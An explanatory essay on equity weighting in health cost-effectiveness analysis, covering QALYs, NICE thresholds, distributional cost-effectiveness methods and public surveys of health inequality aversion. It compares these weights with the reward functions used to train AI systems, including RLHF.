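# Equity weights in health economics as a precedent for fairness in AI objectives

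## What does cost-effectiveness analysis count, and why compare it with an AI objective?

Cost-effectiveness analysis compares what a health programme costs with the health it produces. Governments and insurers use it to decide how to spend limited budgets. In its standard form, the aim is the largest possible total of health, regardless of who receives it, and health economists have argued for decades about whether that is good enough. Some want to multiply the gains of certain people, such as the severely ill or the poor, by an equity weight, which makes a unit of benefit count for more or less depending on who receives it. Others would leave the total alone and judge fairness separately. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a choice that looks similar, because they also steer their systems by a number that sums up effects on many people. How much they can learn from health economists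 depends on how the two kinds of number work.

### One treatment, five quantities

The usual unit of health is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is a year of life multiplied by a score for its quality, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as death. One year in full health is one QALY, and so are two years at a score of 0.5. In England, the scores come from a questionnaire, the EQ-5D, on which patients rate their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. A formula based on the general public's preferences converts the answers into a score. According to a 2026 briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, the score can fall below zero for states that the public considers worse than death.

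Take an invented drug. Without it, patients live four more years at a quality of 0.5, which makes 2 QALYs. With it they live five years at 0.7, which makes 3.5. The drug therefore gains each patient 1.5 QALYs, 0.8 of them from better health during the first four years and 0.7 from the extra year of life. (A real analysis would also discount future costs and health, in England by 3.5% a year.)

Now suppose the drug adds £36,000 to the cost of treating each patient. Dividing the extra cost by the extra QALYs gives an incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) of £24,000 per QALY.

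Whether £24,000 is a good price depends on the cost-effectiveness threshold, the cost per QALY up to which an agency normally accepts a treatment. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises on what the National Health Service (NHS) should fund. Its threshold is a range, which the government raised in April 2026 from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000. The invented drug falls below the new range, so it would normally pass. Above £25,000, the committee appraising a treatment also considers how uncertain the estimate is, benefits the QALY misses and effects on health inequality. The further the ICER rises above £35,000, the stronger the case the committee requires.

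The reason for having a threshold at all is that the NHS budget is fixed. Money for the new drug comes out of some other service, and the patients of that service lose health. Economists call this loss the health opportunity cost. To estimate it, they divide the drug's extra cost by the amount the NHS typically spends to produce one QALY elsewhere. Subtracting the result from the QALYs gained leaves the net health benefit:

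net health benefit = QALYs gained − (extra cost ÷ cost of one QALY elsewhere)

For the invented drug, the answer swings with the last term.

| Cost of one QALY elsewhere in the NHS | QALYs other patients lose | Net health benefit per patient treated |
|---|---|---|
| £15,000 | 2.40 | −0.90 |
| £25,000 | 1.44 | +0.06 |
| £35,000 | 1.03 | +0.47 |

*Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment* explains that comparing an ICER with a threshold is the same calculation in another form. When a treatment adds both cost and health, its net health benefit is positive exactly when its ICER is below the cost of a QALY elsewhere. But the comparison tests whether total health rises only if the threshold equals that cost, and in England it probably does not. *The cost-per-QALY threshold in England* lists four estimates of what the NHS pays for a QALY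 at the margin, ranging from £5,000 to about £18,300, all below even the old threshold. The estimates are for years before 2014, and they are not independent because one core group of researchers produced all four. NICE concedes that it lacks the information on competing programmes needed to set a precise threshold.

*Population-health impact of new drugs* (Naci, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) adds up the effects of 183 drugs that NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020. Patients who received them gained an estimated 3.75 million QALYs, at an extra cost of £75.1 billion. At £15,000 per QALY, the figure that the UK health department uses, the same money would have produced 5 million QALYs in existing services, so the drugs left the population 1.25 million QALYs worse off. That result depends on the £15,000 figure. The drugs cost about £20,000 per QALY on average, and if the NHS's other spending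 cost more than that per QALY, the drugs would have produced a net gain.

### A QALY is a QALY

By design, none of these steps depends on who gains the QALYs. Under NICE's standard method, an extra QALY has the same weight regardless of the recipient's other characteristics, except in specific circumstances. Economists shorten this rule to "a QALY is a QALY".

Defenders of counting every QALY equally regard the rule as a form of equal treatment. Cookson, Mirelman and colleagues (2016), in *Fairer Decisions, Better Health for All*, describe it as an equity principle in its own right, under which a unit of health is worth the same in a banker as in a cleaner. The rule also protects patients who can't be identified. The patients who would benefit from a new drug have names, doctors and often a charity to campaign for them, while those who lose when the money moves are unknown, probably even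 to themselves. Counting a lost QALY the same as a gained one stops the first group from being favoured merely because it is visible. Critics of QALYs sometimes underrate this argument.

Still, treating units of health equally is not the same as treating people equally, and scholars disagree about what to call the rule. *The application of the QALY measure*, a review about older patients, classes it as more egalitarian than utilitarian. *Using Cost-Effectiveness Analysis to Address Health Equity Concerns* (Cookson, Mirelman and colleagues, 2017) calls the aim behind it "quasi-utilitarian". Both labels fit, since the first describes the equal treatment of units and the second describes the focus on their total.

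The best-known objection is based on this difference. Suppose the same operation gives two people ten more years of life. One returns to full health and gains 10 QALYs. The other has a lasting disability that puts her quality score at 0.7, so she gains 7. *Refined utilitarianism in practice* explains that critics call this "double jeopardy" because she is already worse off and then ranks lower for treatment as a result. Agencies decide for whole groups of patients and seldom, if ever, run separate calculations for disabled people, so in practice they would not offer the operation to one of the two and refuse it to the other. But the problem does arise when a treatment is for a condition that itself leaves people disabled, because saving their lives then yields fewer QALYs than saving the lives of people who recover completely.

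Critics of the rule that every QALY has equal value disagree about age. *Incorporating equity in economic evaluations* reports the complaint that the rule is ageist, presumably because older people have fewer years left to gain. Supporters of the "fair innings" idea argue instead that the young should get more than equal value, because older people have already had more of a normal lifespan. Anyone who wants to replace the rule has to settle disputes like this one.

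The total leaves out who gains health and who loses it. Suppose 1,000 patients receive the invented drug and a QALY elsewhere costs £15,000. They gain 1,500 QALYs and other patients lose 2,400, a net loss of 900. That figure is the same whether the gains all go to the richest fifth of the population or the poorest, and whoever bears the losses. Cookson and colleagues show in their 2016 paper how much this can matter, using a hypothetical programme whose benefits go mostly to poor people. The programme favours the poor if everyone shares the opportunity cost equally. But if the money comes out of services the poor rely on most, it favours the rich and leaves the poorest group with less health than before.

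The total also doesn't depend on how badly off people were at the start. Lifting someone from 0.2 to 0.4 for a year counts as much as lifting someone from 0.7 to 0.9. The drug's 1.5 QALYs are an average, so every patient could gain 1.5, or half could gain 3 and the rest nothing. *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2025) attributes the focus on average effects over other features of the distribution to the prevailing utilitarian outlook in health economics.

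### Inside the number or beside it

One response is to include fairness in the calculation. If the drug's patients are very ill, an agency might multiply their QALY gains by an equity weight and give everyone else's QALYs a weight of 1. For each patient treated, the patient gains 1.5 QALYs and others lose 2.4, so any equity weight above 1.6 makes the drug's net health benefit positive. An analyst can set such weights directly or derive them from a social welfare function, a formula that combines people's outcomes into one number for ranking policies.

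The other response is to keep fairness as a separate criterion. The committee then sees a net health benefit of −0.9 per patient alongside who gains and who loses, and decides whether the fairer distribution is worth the lost health. Cookson, Griffin and colleagues lean toward this approach in *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Comes of Age* (2021). They want analysis to give people new information about equity to deliberate over, and they reject a universal equity formula that would replace deliberation.

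NICE allows its committees to take extra considerations into account either in discussion or by weighting QALYs. When they use weights, it asks for the net health benefit with and without them. A committee may then recommend a treatment that lowers total health, but it can see this from the unweighted figure.

### The number that trains an AI system

A modern AI system contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, and training changes them to improve the system's score on some measure. In reinforcement learning, a rule called the reward function scores each output, and training maximizes that score by making high-scoring outputs more likely.

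Developers can write an explicit scoring rule for some tasks, such as 1 for a correct answer to a sum and 0 for a wrong one, but not for a task like giving good advice to someone going through a divorce. Developers of chatbots therefore use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people read two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. The developers use many thousands of these comparisons to train a second system, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, with a statistical formula that converts the choices into scores. They then use the reward model's score as the reward when training the chatbot. The reward model can rate millions of answers that no person reads.

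An evaluation function is a measure that people use to judge or compare AI systems, such as the share of test questions each one answers correctly. It need not be the measure used to train them. A developer uses the result to decide whether to release the system, fix it or drop it.

An ICER is much closer to an evaluation score than to a reward. Cookson and colleagues insisted in 2017 that economic evaluation is an input into decisions and not an algorithm for making them. NICE's committees use it this way. They read the ICER, question the model behind it and sometimes decide against it. A reward goes straight into the training procedure, so if it leaves something out, no committee can correct for the omission before it affects the system, although people can still inspect the result afterwards.

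The analogy between the two fields is therefore narrow. Both reduce outcomes for many people to one number, in which a gain for some can hide a loss for others. Suppose 90% of the requests in a chatbot's training are in English and 10% are in Swahili. A change that raises the average reward by 0.2 on English requests and lowers it by 1.0 on Swahili requests raises the overall average by 0.08, so training favours it. Swahili speakers are in the same position as the patients who lose a service to pay for someone else's drug.

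*Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) borrows the idea of a social planner from welfare economics. The planner is a real or fictitious figure who represents society's preferences and sets the weights on different people's outcomes. In the simplest scheme everyone's weight is 1, which is the QALY rule applied to an outcome other than health.

Differences in units, optimisation pressure and authority could invalidate the comparison. A QALY has fixed points at full health and at death, and a QALY lost in one clinic is meant to be the same size as a QALY gained in another, whereas a reward model's score is derived from people's choices between pairs of answers. NICE recommends around 70 treatments a year, each after a committee discussion, while a training procedure repeatedly adjusts a system in whatever direction raises the reward. In England the government set the new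 threshold, and NICE defends the government's role on the ground that taxpayers fund the service. The company that builds a commercial chatbot usually chooses its reward.

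## How does distributional cost-effectiveness analysis turn fairness into a number?

Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis (DCEA) is cost-effectiveness analysis that shows how benefits and opportunity costs are distributed across social groups. An analyst can stop at that breakdown or use equity weights to combine it into a single number.

### Picking the weights directly

A direct equity weight depends on some characteristic of the people who gain. For example, QALYs for people in the poorest areas might count double. Cookson and colleagues noted in 2017 that many of the systems health economists have proposed leave out income and class, and weight people by how ill they are now or by how much health they will have over their whole lives. *A cost-based equity weight for use in the economic evaluation*, a case study about Indigenous Australians, describes a variant that instead adjusts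 a programme's costs to allow for the extra resources needed to improve people's access to care.

An equity weight has to apply to everyone who has the characteristic that justifies it, including those who lose health. The invented drug, whose 1,000 patients gain 1,500 QALYs while others lose 2,400, needed a weight above 1.6 when the weight applied only to its own patients. But suppose these patients get the weight because they all come from the poorer half of the population, and the losses fall equally on both halves. The poorer half then gains 1,500 QALYs and loses 1,200, a net gain of 300, while the richer half loses 1,200. The weight on the poorer half's health would have to exceed 4. If the poorer half bears two-thirds of the losses, it loses 1,600 QALYs, more than it gains, so no weight on its health can justify the drug.

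Direct weights have two other drawbacks. Someone has to pick a number for every group, with no rule to keep the numbers consistent. The weights also stay the same when the facts change, so if a group's QALYs count double today, they will still count double after the group has caught up with everyone else.

A formula can keep equity weights consistent. Skarda, Lomas and Cookson (2026) distinguish two kinds of weight in *The Apparent Discrepancy Between Social Inequality in Disability-Free and Quality-Adjusted Life Expectancy*. Rank-dependent weights depend only on a group's rank from worst-off to best-off. Level-dependent weights depend on how much health the group has, so they shrink as the gap between groups closes. They usually come from a social welfare function.

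### Deriving the weights from a welfare function

The idea comes from research on income. In 1970 the economist Anthony Atkinson proposed measuring inequality by finding the income that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual unequal distribution. Serge-Christophe Kolm published an alternative in 1976. In 1991 Adam Wagstaff brought the approach to health economics by suggesting that the function behind Atkinson's index be used to combine the total of QALYs with their distribution. Bleichrodt (1997) pointed out that Wagstaff did not show how to measure the function's parameters by experiment, so health economists had no values to use for them.

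In health, the corresponding quantity is the equally distributed equivalent (EDE), the level of health which, if everyone had it, would be judged as good as the actual unequal distribution. Asaria, Griffin and Cookson (2015), in *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, a tutorial on the method, give both versions:

Atkinson: EDE = [(1/n) × Σ hᵢ^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε))

Kolm: EDE = −(1/α) × ln[(1/n) × Σ e^(−αhᵢ)]

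Here n is the number of people, hᵢ is the health of person i, and Σ means adding up over everyone. ln is the natural logarithm, and e is its base, about 2.718. Health usually means quality-adjusted life expectancy at birth, the number of QALYs a newborn in a given group can expect over a lifetime. The inequality aversion parameters, ε (epsilon) and α (alpha), set how much total health may be given up for a more equal distribution.

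Suppose a population consists of two equal-sized groups, one with 60.2 QALYs per person over a lifetime and the other with 72.2, roughly what Asaria and colleagues estimated for men in the most and least deprived fifths of areas in England. The average is 66.2. When ε is 0, the Atkinson EDE equals this average. (At ε = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so analysts use its limit, the geometric mean.) As ε rises, the EDE falls towards the health of the worse-off group. At ε = 10.95 it is 63.6, so someone with that much aversion to inequality would give up an average of 2.6 QALYs per person to give everyone equal health.

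The equity weight comes from how much the EDE rises when one person's health rises slightly. Differentiating the Atkinson formula with respect to the health of person j gives:

rise in EDE per unit of health gained by j = (1/n) × (EDE ÷ hⱼ)^ε

The number of people and the EDE are the same whoever gains, so they cancel when we compare two people, leaving only each person's health to the power −ε. A small gain to the worse-off group therefore counts (72.2 ÷ 60.2)^ε times as much as the same gain to the better-off group.

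| ε | Weight on a small gain to the worse-off group (better-off group = 1) | EDE, in QALYs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 66.2 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 65.9 |
| 3.5 | 1.9 | 65.3 |
| 10.95 | 7.3 | 63.6 |
| 30 | about 230 | 61.6 |

The value 10.95 is the median from a survey of the English public, reported in *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England* (Robson, Asaria and colleagues, 2016). At ε = 30, hardly anything matters except the health of the worst-off.

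These weights hold only for small gains at the current distribution. If the worse-off group's health rose from 60.2 to 66.2 QALYs, its weight at ε = 10.95 would fall from 7.3 to 2.6, and at full equality it would be 1. So analysts can use one parameter to calculate every group's weight and recalculate it as health changes, which they can't do with direct weights.

Kolm's function works in the same way, except that each person's weight is proportional to e^(−αh). The ratio between two groups' weights then depends on the difference in their health, here 12 QALYs, and at α = 0.15 it is 6.0. If everyone gained 10 QALYs, the difference would still be 12 and the Kolm weight would stay at 6.0, but the Atkinson weight at ε = 10.95 would fall from 7.3 to 5.6 because the proportional gap would narrow. If everyone's health doubled instead, the Atkinson weight would stay at 7.3 and the Kolm weight would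 rise to about 37. Choosing between the two functions means deciding whether inequality is a matter of ratios or of differences, which health data can't settle.

The exponent also magnifies the effect of how analysts measure health. Skarda and colleagues used a 2018 survey of 7,280 people in England to estimate lifetime health in several ways. Using quality scores from the EQ-5D questionnaire, they estimated that people in the most deprived fifth of areas could expect 66.37 QALYs and those in the least deprived fifth 77.63, which gave the most deprived group a weight of 4.79 at ε = 10. When they counted only years in self-reported good health, the figures were 51.43 and 69.96, and the weight rose to 21.69 at the same ε. The second measure exaggerates the gap because it treats every year in less than good health as worth nothing.

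### The steps of an analysis: bowel cancer screening

In practice the welfare function comes last. Asaria and colleagues explain the earlier steps through a study of the NHS Bowel Cancer Screening Programme, which posts a test kit every two years to people aged 60 to 74. Recipients collect stool samples and send them to a laboratory, and those who test positive are invited for a colonoscopy. Many people never return the kit, and the rate varies a lot. In the study's estimates, 73% of women in the least deprived areas returned it, but only 38% of men in the most deprived areas with the largest share of residents from the Indian subcontinent. (The figure for women is for areas with a smaller share of such residents.)

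The study compared four strategies:

- no screening
- standard screening
- standard screening plus a universal reminder, a letter endorsed by the family doctor that goes to everyone eligible, costs £3.50 per person and raises uptake by 6 percentage points
- standard screening plus a targeted reminder, a personally signed letter with a tailored information pack that costs £7 and raises uptake by 12 points

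The targeted reminder goes only to people in the two most deprived fifths of areas and in the areas with the largest share of residents from the Indian subcontinent. The researchers took indicative figures for the costs and effects of both reminders from studies of similar letters.

The analysis starts with baseline health, which is the lifetime health of the whole population. This includes people who will never be screened, because anyone might lose care when money moves to the screening programme. Asaria and colleagues divided the population into 20 groups by sex, area deprivation and area ethnic make-up. Men in the most deprived areas had the lowest figure, 60.22 QALYs, and women in the least deprived areas had the highest, 74.84. They had no national data on health by their measure of ethnic make-up, so they assumed it made no difference to baseline health.

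**Changes by group.** Next they ran an existing model of bowel cancer for a million people, separately for each group. They assumed that the disease was equally common and severe in every group, so nearly all the differences in benefit came from who returned the kit and who went for the colonoscopy.

Standard screening cost £72 million over the lifetime of the million people. At £20,000 per QALY, that money would have produced 3,600 QALYs elsewhere in the NHS, which is the opportunity cost of screening. The main analysis divided this loss equally across the population. For example, women in areas of average deprivation with fewer residents from the Indian subcontinent made up 10% of the population, so the researchers subtracted 360 QALYs from that group's gains.

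After this subtraction, standard screening still produced about 40,000 QALYs per million people. The targeted reminder added about 1,200 and the universal reminder about 2,300. The universal reminder produced roughly 1,000 more QALYs than the targeted one, or about nine hours of healthy life per person. An ordinary cost-effectiveness analysis would have stopped at this comparison.

Every group gained from screening, but the healthiest gained most. Women in the least deprived areas gained about 0.07 QALYs each from the standard programme, while men in the most deprived areas gained about 0.02. No screening left health the most equal of the four strategies on all 11 inequality measures the researchers calculated, which is a good reason not to judge a health programme by inequality alone.

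The decision-maker must also judge which inequalities are unfair. Women live longer than men, for example, and a decision-maker may or may not regard that as an injustice that the NHS should correct. If not, the analyst can remove the difference by estimating how much health is associated with each characteristic and then predicting everyone's health as if they were male. Under the targeted reminder, this lowers the figure for women in the least deprived areas from 74.91 QALYs to 72.20, the same as for men there. Differences by each of three characteristics can be judged fair or unfair, which gives eight combinations. Only the judgement about deprivation affected which strategy ranked best. When differences by deprivation counted as fair, the universal reminder ranked best at every level of inequality aversion tested.

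Dominance tests can rule out some options without requiring a value for ε or α. In the simplest test, one option beats another if no group is worse off and at least one is better off. The universal reminder beats both no screening and standard screening by that test.

Other tests take inequality into account. One, published by the economist Anthony Shorrocks in 1983, adds up the population's health person by person, from the least healthy to the healthiest. If one option's running total is never below another's and is above it somewhere, every welfare function that values health and doesn't favour inequality will rank that option higher. This test ranks both reminders above no screening. An older test by Atkinson uses shares of total health instead of running totals, and it ranks the targeted reminder above standard screening. Neither test could rank one reminder above the other. The targeted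 reminder gives more to the most deprived, so its running total is higher at the start, but the universal reminder's is higher by the end.

**The welfare function** is the first step where ε and α matter. The universal reminder has the higher EDE when inequality aversion is low, and the targeted reminder overtakes it above ε = 8 or α = 0.12. Both thresholds imply that a small gain to a man in the most deprived areas counts a little over four times as much as the same gain to a man in the least deprived areas. Anyone who would give it more weight than that should choose the targeted reminder and accept the loss of 1,000 QALYs. Robson and colleagues drew that conclusion from their survey estimate of ε, which was 10.95.

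### What happens when the worst-off pay

Asaria and colleagues describe the equal sharing of opportunity costs as "convenient but not evidence based". To see how much the results depended on it, they reran the analysis with all the costs falling on the least healthy group and then on the healthiest. The total for each strategy stayed the same in both cases, but the ranking by EDE changed.

| Who bears the opportunity costs | Best strategy at ε = 1 | Best at ε = 7 | Best at ε = 30 |
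|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | Universal reminder | Universal reminder | Targeted reminder |
| The least healthy group | Universal reminder | Standard screening | No screening |
| The healthiest group | Universal reminder | Targeted reminder | Targeted reminder |

When everyone shared the costs, the dominance tests ruled out the option of no screening. In the middle row, where the least healthy bear all the costs, a decision-maker with very high aversion to inequality should abolish the programme.

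Men in the most deprived areas make up about 8% of the population. If they alone bore the loss of the 3,600 QALYs that standard screening displaces, each would lose roughly 0.045 QALYs, about twice what they gain from screening. At ε = 30, their loss outweighs almost any gain to healthier people. The targeted reminder, which is meant to help deprived areas, ranks last of the four in this case.

The true distribution lies somewhere between these two unrealistic extremes, and economists still disagree about where. The University of York's *Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis (DCEA)* reading list includes a 2026 report on how to interpret "contrasting evidence" about who benefits from NHS spending. This uncertainty is a serious weakness of the method, since an analyst can follow every step correctly and still recommend the wrong option because of a guess about patients whom nobody has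 identified.

### The equity impact plane

Many decisions don't depend on ε. To find those that do, Cookson and colleagues plot each option on a chart they call the equity impact plane. The vertical axis shows the option's effect on total health and the horizontal axis shows its effect on equity, both after subtracting opportunity costs. Options that improve both or harm both need no weighing. A trade-off arises only when an option raises total health but makes it less equal, or lowers total health but makes it more equal.

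*Distributional impact of the Malawian Essential Health Package* (Arnold, Nkhoma and Griffin, 2020) places 73 treatments and preventive measures on such a plane. The package lists the services that Malawi's government aims to make available to everyone. The paper measures health in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which count healthy years lost to illness or early death, so averting one is much like gaining a QALY. Vaccinating an infant against rotavirus, for instance, averts 0.14 DALYs and costs $0.69. The same money would avert about 0.01 DALYs elsewhere in the health service, which leaves a net benefit of 0.13 DALYs averted.

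They then divided each benefit and each opportunity cost among five wealth groups, using household surveys of who falls ill and who seeks care. The poorest fifth of the population received 38% of the rotavirus vaccine's direct benefit and bore 23% of its opportunity cost. The richest fifth received 11% and bore 16%. Vaccination therefore improves both total health and equity, as do most of the 73 measures.

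| | Reduces inequality | Increases inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Raises total health | 43 | 7 |
| Lowers total health | 13 | 10 |

Only the 20 measures in the top right and bottom left cells involve a trade-off. Arnold and colleagues had no estimate of aversion for Malawi, so they used a value from England, ε = 10. Choosing by total health alone would select 50 measures, and choosing by EDE would add only treatment for high cholesterol. The total stayed at 51 when they raised ε to 25.

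The weights had little effect partly because the wealth groups in Malawi differ less in health than the areas of England do. Healthy life expectancy ranged from 49.85 years in the poorest fifth to 55.30 in the middle fifth, which at ε = 10 gives the poorest a weight of about 2.8 relative to the middle group. Most of the measures were also clearly good or clearly bad for total health, so a moderate weight could not change the conclusion.

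The estimates of inequality were more sensitive to assumptions. When the researchers moved somewhat more of the opportunity cost onto the two poorest groups, the number of measures that reduced inequality fell from 56 to 49. When they assumed that disease was equally common in all five groups, it fell to 34, and the package overall appeared to widen inequality. The list of measures worth funding barely changed in either case.

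### Threshold analysis

When a decision does involve a trade-off, an analyst can avoid committing to a value of ε by calculating the threshold at which two options have the same EDE, such as the switch at ε = 8 in the bowel cancer study. Pandya, Zhu and colleagues, in *A Threshold Inequality Aversion Parameter Approach to Interpret Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Results*, propose reporting this threshold and comparing it with a range of plausible values. If the threshold lies below the range, any plausible decision-maker should choose the fairer option. If it lies above the range, they should choose the more cost-effective one, and if it falls inside, the decision needs further discussion. They compare this to the ICER, which analysts also calculate first and then judge against a separate standard.

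In *The Conventional Cost‐Effectiveness and Distributional Cost‐Effectiveness of Semaglutide for Obesity Treatment*, Kulkarni, Hutton and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to a choice between the weight-loss drug semaglutide and stomach-reducing surgery. They modelled Black and White Americans aged 65 to 70 with severe obesity and heart disease. Surgery produced an average of 9.08 QALYs per person, compared with 8.90 for the drug. Each extra QALY cost about $53,700, well under their limit of $100,000. But White patients gained about 0.20 QALYs from having surgery instead of the drug, while Black patients gained only 0.08, partly because Black patients tend to lose less weight after the operation and have more complications.

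Semaglutide overtook surgery only when ε was at least 14.72. Kulkarni and colleagues considered 0.5 to 3.0 plausible, so they concluded that surgery was the better choice. They also mention a recent survey of Americans that found a median ε of 12, with wide disagreement. Given that survey, 14.72 no longer looks implausible. With threshold analysis, the analyst doesn't have to choose a single ε, but someone still has to choose the plausible range, and the strength of the conclusion here depends on that choice.

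The threshold also depends on the other inputs. *Efficiency and equity of community-based falls prevention pathways* reports that when a QALY elsewhere cost £20,000, the same strategy was best at every level of aversion tested. At £30,000, one strategy was best at ε = 0 and ε = 5, and a different one at ε = 11. Whether a disagreement about fairness changes which strategy is best may therefore depend on an estimate of NHS productivity.

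Agencies that use cost per QALY can express the result in that form too. *The Inequality-Adjusted Incremental Cost-Effectiveness Ratio* shows that an ICER adjusted with equity weights leads to the same decisions as an equity-weighted net health benefit. Dividing the ordinary ICER by the adjusted one gives a multiplier for the cost-effectiveness threshold. For hypothetical treatments of 1,336 diseases in England, with medium inequality aversion and opportunity costs spread evenly across social groups, the multiplier ranged from 0.96 to 1.18, excluding extremes. A £25,000 threshold would therefore become £24,000 to £29,500. The adjustment is modest, even though the method can count one person's QALY several times as much as another's, because most diseases affect both rich and poor. The large weights therefore apply to only part of each treatment's benefit, and they also apply to the opportunity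 costs.

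## Where do the weights come from, and how firm are they?

ε expresses a value judgement that analysts can't derive from health data, so economists usually ask the public. The most common method is a benefit trade-off, in which people choose repeatedly between a programme that produces more total health and one that does more for the worse-off. The point at which they switch from one to the other reveals their ε.

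### Seven choices

In the English survey by Robson and colleagues, respondents learned that the richest fifth of people could expect 74 years in full health and the poorest fifth 62. They then chose between two government programmes, or called them equally good. Programme A would give the richest fifth 7 more years and the poorest fifth 3, while Programme B would give them 3 and 8.

This first choice is easy for most people, since B produces more health in total (11 years against 10) and also narrows the gap. In the next six questions, A stayed the same while B's gain for the poor fell by a year each time, from 8 to 2. The totals are equal in the second question. From the third onwards, choosing B means giving up some total health for a smaller gap.

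Suppose a respondent chooses B when it gives the poor 4 years but switches to A when B gives them only 3. Analysts assume she would be indifferent between the programmes at the midpoint, 3.5 years. Programme A would then leave the poor with 65 years and the rich with 81, and B would leave them with 65.5 and 77. The Atkinson formula gives both outcomes the same EDE when ε is 10.95, so analysts assign her that value.

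*Health Inequality Aversion and Rank-Dependent Income Weights in the Netherlands* (Robson, Harlass and Brück, 2026) uses the same seven choices and lists the value that each switching point implies.

| Gain to the poor at which B is as good as A | Implied ε | Weight on a small gain to the poor (rich = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 0 | 1.0 |
| 5.5 years | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 4.5 years | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| 4 years | 7.4 | 3.7 |
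| 3.5 years | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| 3 years | infinite | infinite |

Some respondents choose B even when it gives the poor only 2 years and so leaves both groups worse off than A does. Economists call them egalitarians, and no value of ε fits their answers, because under the Atkinson formula, a loss to everyone is never an improvement.

The scale is very coarse near the bottom of the table. Someone who picks B at 4 years and A at 3 could have any ε above 7.4, since anyone with a finite ε prefers A once both programmes give the poor the same 3 years. The value 10.95 comes from the convention of taking the midpoint. Robson and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 10.95 to 10.95 for it. The interval has no width because the median stayed in the same answer category when they resampled their data, so it doesn't show that ε is known precisely.

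### The same answer in England and the United States

The English survey had 244 usable responses. About 82% of respondents would give up some total health to reduce inequality, including 27% who were egalitarians. Another 16% favoured the rich, and 3% maximised total health. Robson and colleagues derived 10.95 and a weight of about 7 from the median respondent, who switched between 4 and 3 years.

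Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson (2026), in *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US*, put almost the same questions to 965 Americans and got 440 usable responses. They had no direct data on lifetime health by income, so they estimated it at 58 years for the poorest fifth and 72 for the richest. The median respondent switched at the same point as in England, which, with these starting figures, gives an ε of 9.1 and a weight of 7.2.

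Only 35 of the 440 respondents (8%) gave that median answer, while 41% were egalitarians and 33% favoured the rich. Almost two-thirds chose the same programme all seven times. Shimamoto and colleagues suspect that some of them did so to get through a difficult questionnaire quickly.

In a larger American survey, Slejko, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Health Inequality Aversion in the United States*, analysed 1,290 of 2,064 completed responses. They described the groups by a range of social disadvantages and gave them 59 and 69 years. The median respondent again switched between 4 and 3 years, and this time ε came out at 12.12 and the weight at 6.7. (The drug company Genentech paid for the survey and one of its employees helped design it, but the median answer matches the other two.)

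So the three values of ε, 9.1, 10.95 and 12.12, all come from one answer, and differ because the surveys showed different health gaps. Slejko and colleagues warn that people may pay little attention to the size of the gap, in which case surveys that show a small gap will produce a large ε. This may have happened in Australia, where the Dutch paper lists a median ε of 27.16, but Boujaoude, Dalziel and colleagues, in *Aversion to income, ethnic, and geographic related health inequality*, put the weight on the poorest fifth at only about 5. An ε of 27 gives a weight of 5 when the gap in lifetime health is about 6%, whereas the gap in the English questionnaire was 19%. Comparing surveys by their weights is therefore safer, and applying an ε from one survey to a much larger gap is risky.

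### Concern for the poor or for the sick?

In these surveys the better-off group was always the healthier one, so people who chose B may have wanted to help the poor, the unhealthy or both. Robson, O'Donnell and Van Ourti (2023), in *Aversion to Health Inequality*, designed an experiment to separate these motives. In it, 337 people in the UK divided a budget among three imaginary individuals, who each converted resources into healthy years at a different rate. In the first ten rounds participants saw only the individuals' initials. In the next ten they also saw incomes, which the researchers had assigned at random so that the poor were not always the hardest to help.

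The median ε was 3.2 in the anonymous rounds. It was 3.5, the figure that later appeared in a NICE appraisal, when the researchers estimated it together with a separate weight for income. The extra weight for low income was small for the median participant. Together, ε and the income weight made a small gain to a poor person with 62 healthy years count 2.4 times as much as the same gain to a rich person with 74, about a third of the weight in the earlier English survey. Telling participants that low income had caused the differences in health had no effect on average.

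Even 3.5 may be too high. Resources never had diminishing returns in the experiment, so the only way to maximise total health was to give everything to one person. The researchers acknowledge that this may have pushed people towards equality.

Participants also disagreed widely. In the rounds with incomes, a tenth had an ε below 1 and another tenth had one above 45. When the researchers fitted a single ε to everybody's anonymous choices, they got 1.4, less than half the median. They then simulated a choice between a policy that produced more health and one that distributed it more equally. Without income weights, the first policy came out ahead under the single fitted value, and the second came out ahead under the median. 51.3% of participants would have voted for the second. The same data therefore supported either policy, depending on how the researchers combined people's views.

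The Dutch survey by Robson and colleagues used the seven choices again, but respondents made them twice, first for unlabelled groups and then for the richest and poorest fifths. The main analysis kept 472 of the 1,101 respondents. The median was 5.36 in both rounds, which gives a weight of 2.6. About 52% of respondents gave the same answers both times, 31% did more for the worse-off group once they knew it was poor, and 18% did less.

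A different kind of survey, the discrete-choice experiment, varies several features of each option at once and estimates how much each one matters. Cadham, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Developing Direct Equity Weights for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, used one to survey 1,203 Americans. The options differed in patients' health, health improvement, waiting time, income and experience of racial discrimination. Other groups received weights of 1.19 to 2.30 relative to people who had high incomes and were unlikely to face discrimination. But respondents most preferred programmes that targeted no group, and Cadham and colleagues question whether weights represent such preferences accurately.

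| Country | Study | Responses analysed | Median ε | Weight on the worse-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | Robson and colleagues | 244 | 10.95 | 7.0 |
| US | Shimamoto and colleagues | 440 | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| US | Slejko and colleagues | 1,290 | 12.12 | 6.7 |
| UK (sliders) | Robson and colleagues | 337 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Netherlands | Robson and colleagues | 472 | 5.36 | 2.6 |
| US (discrete choice) | Cadham and colleagues | 1,203 | – | 1.2–2.3 |

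### What moves the answers

The findings of older British studies vary even more. *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health* (McNamara, Holmes and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 15 studies and classed eight as evidence of aversion to inequality in lifetime health, two as evidence of no aversion and five as mixed.

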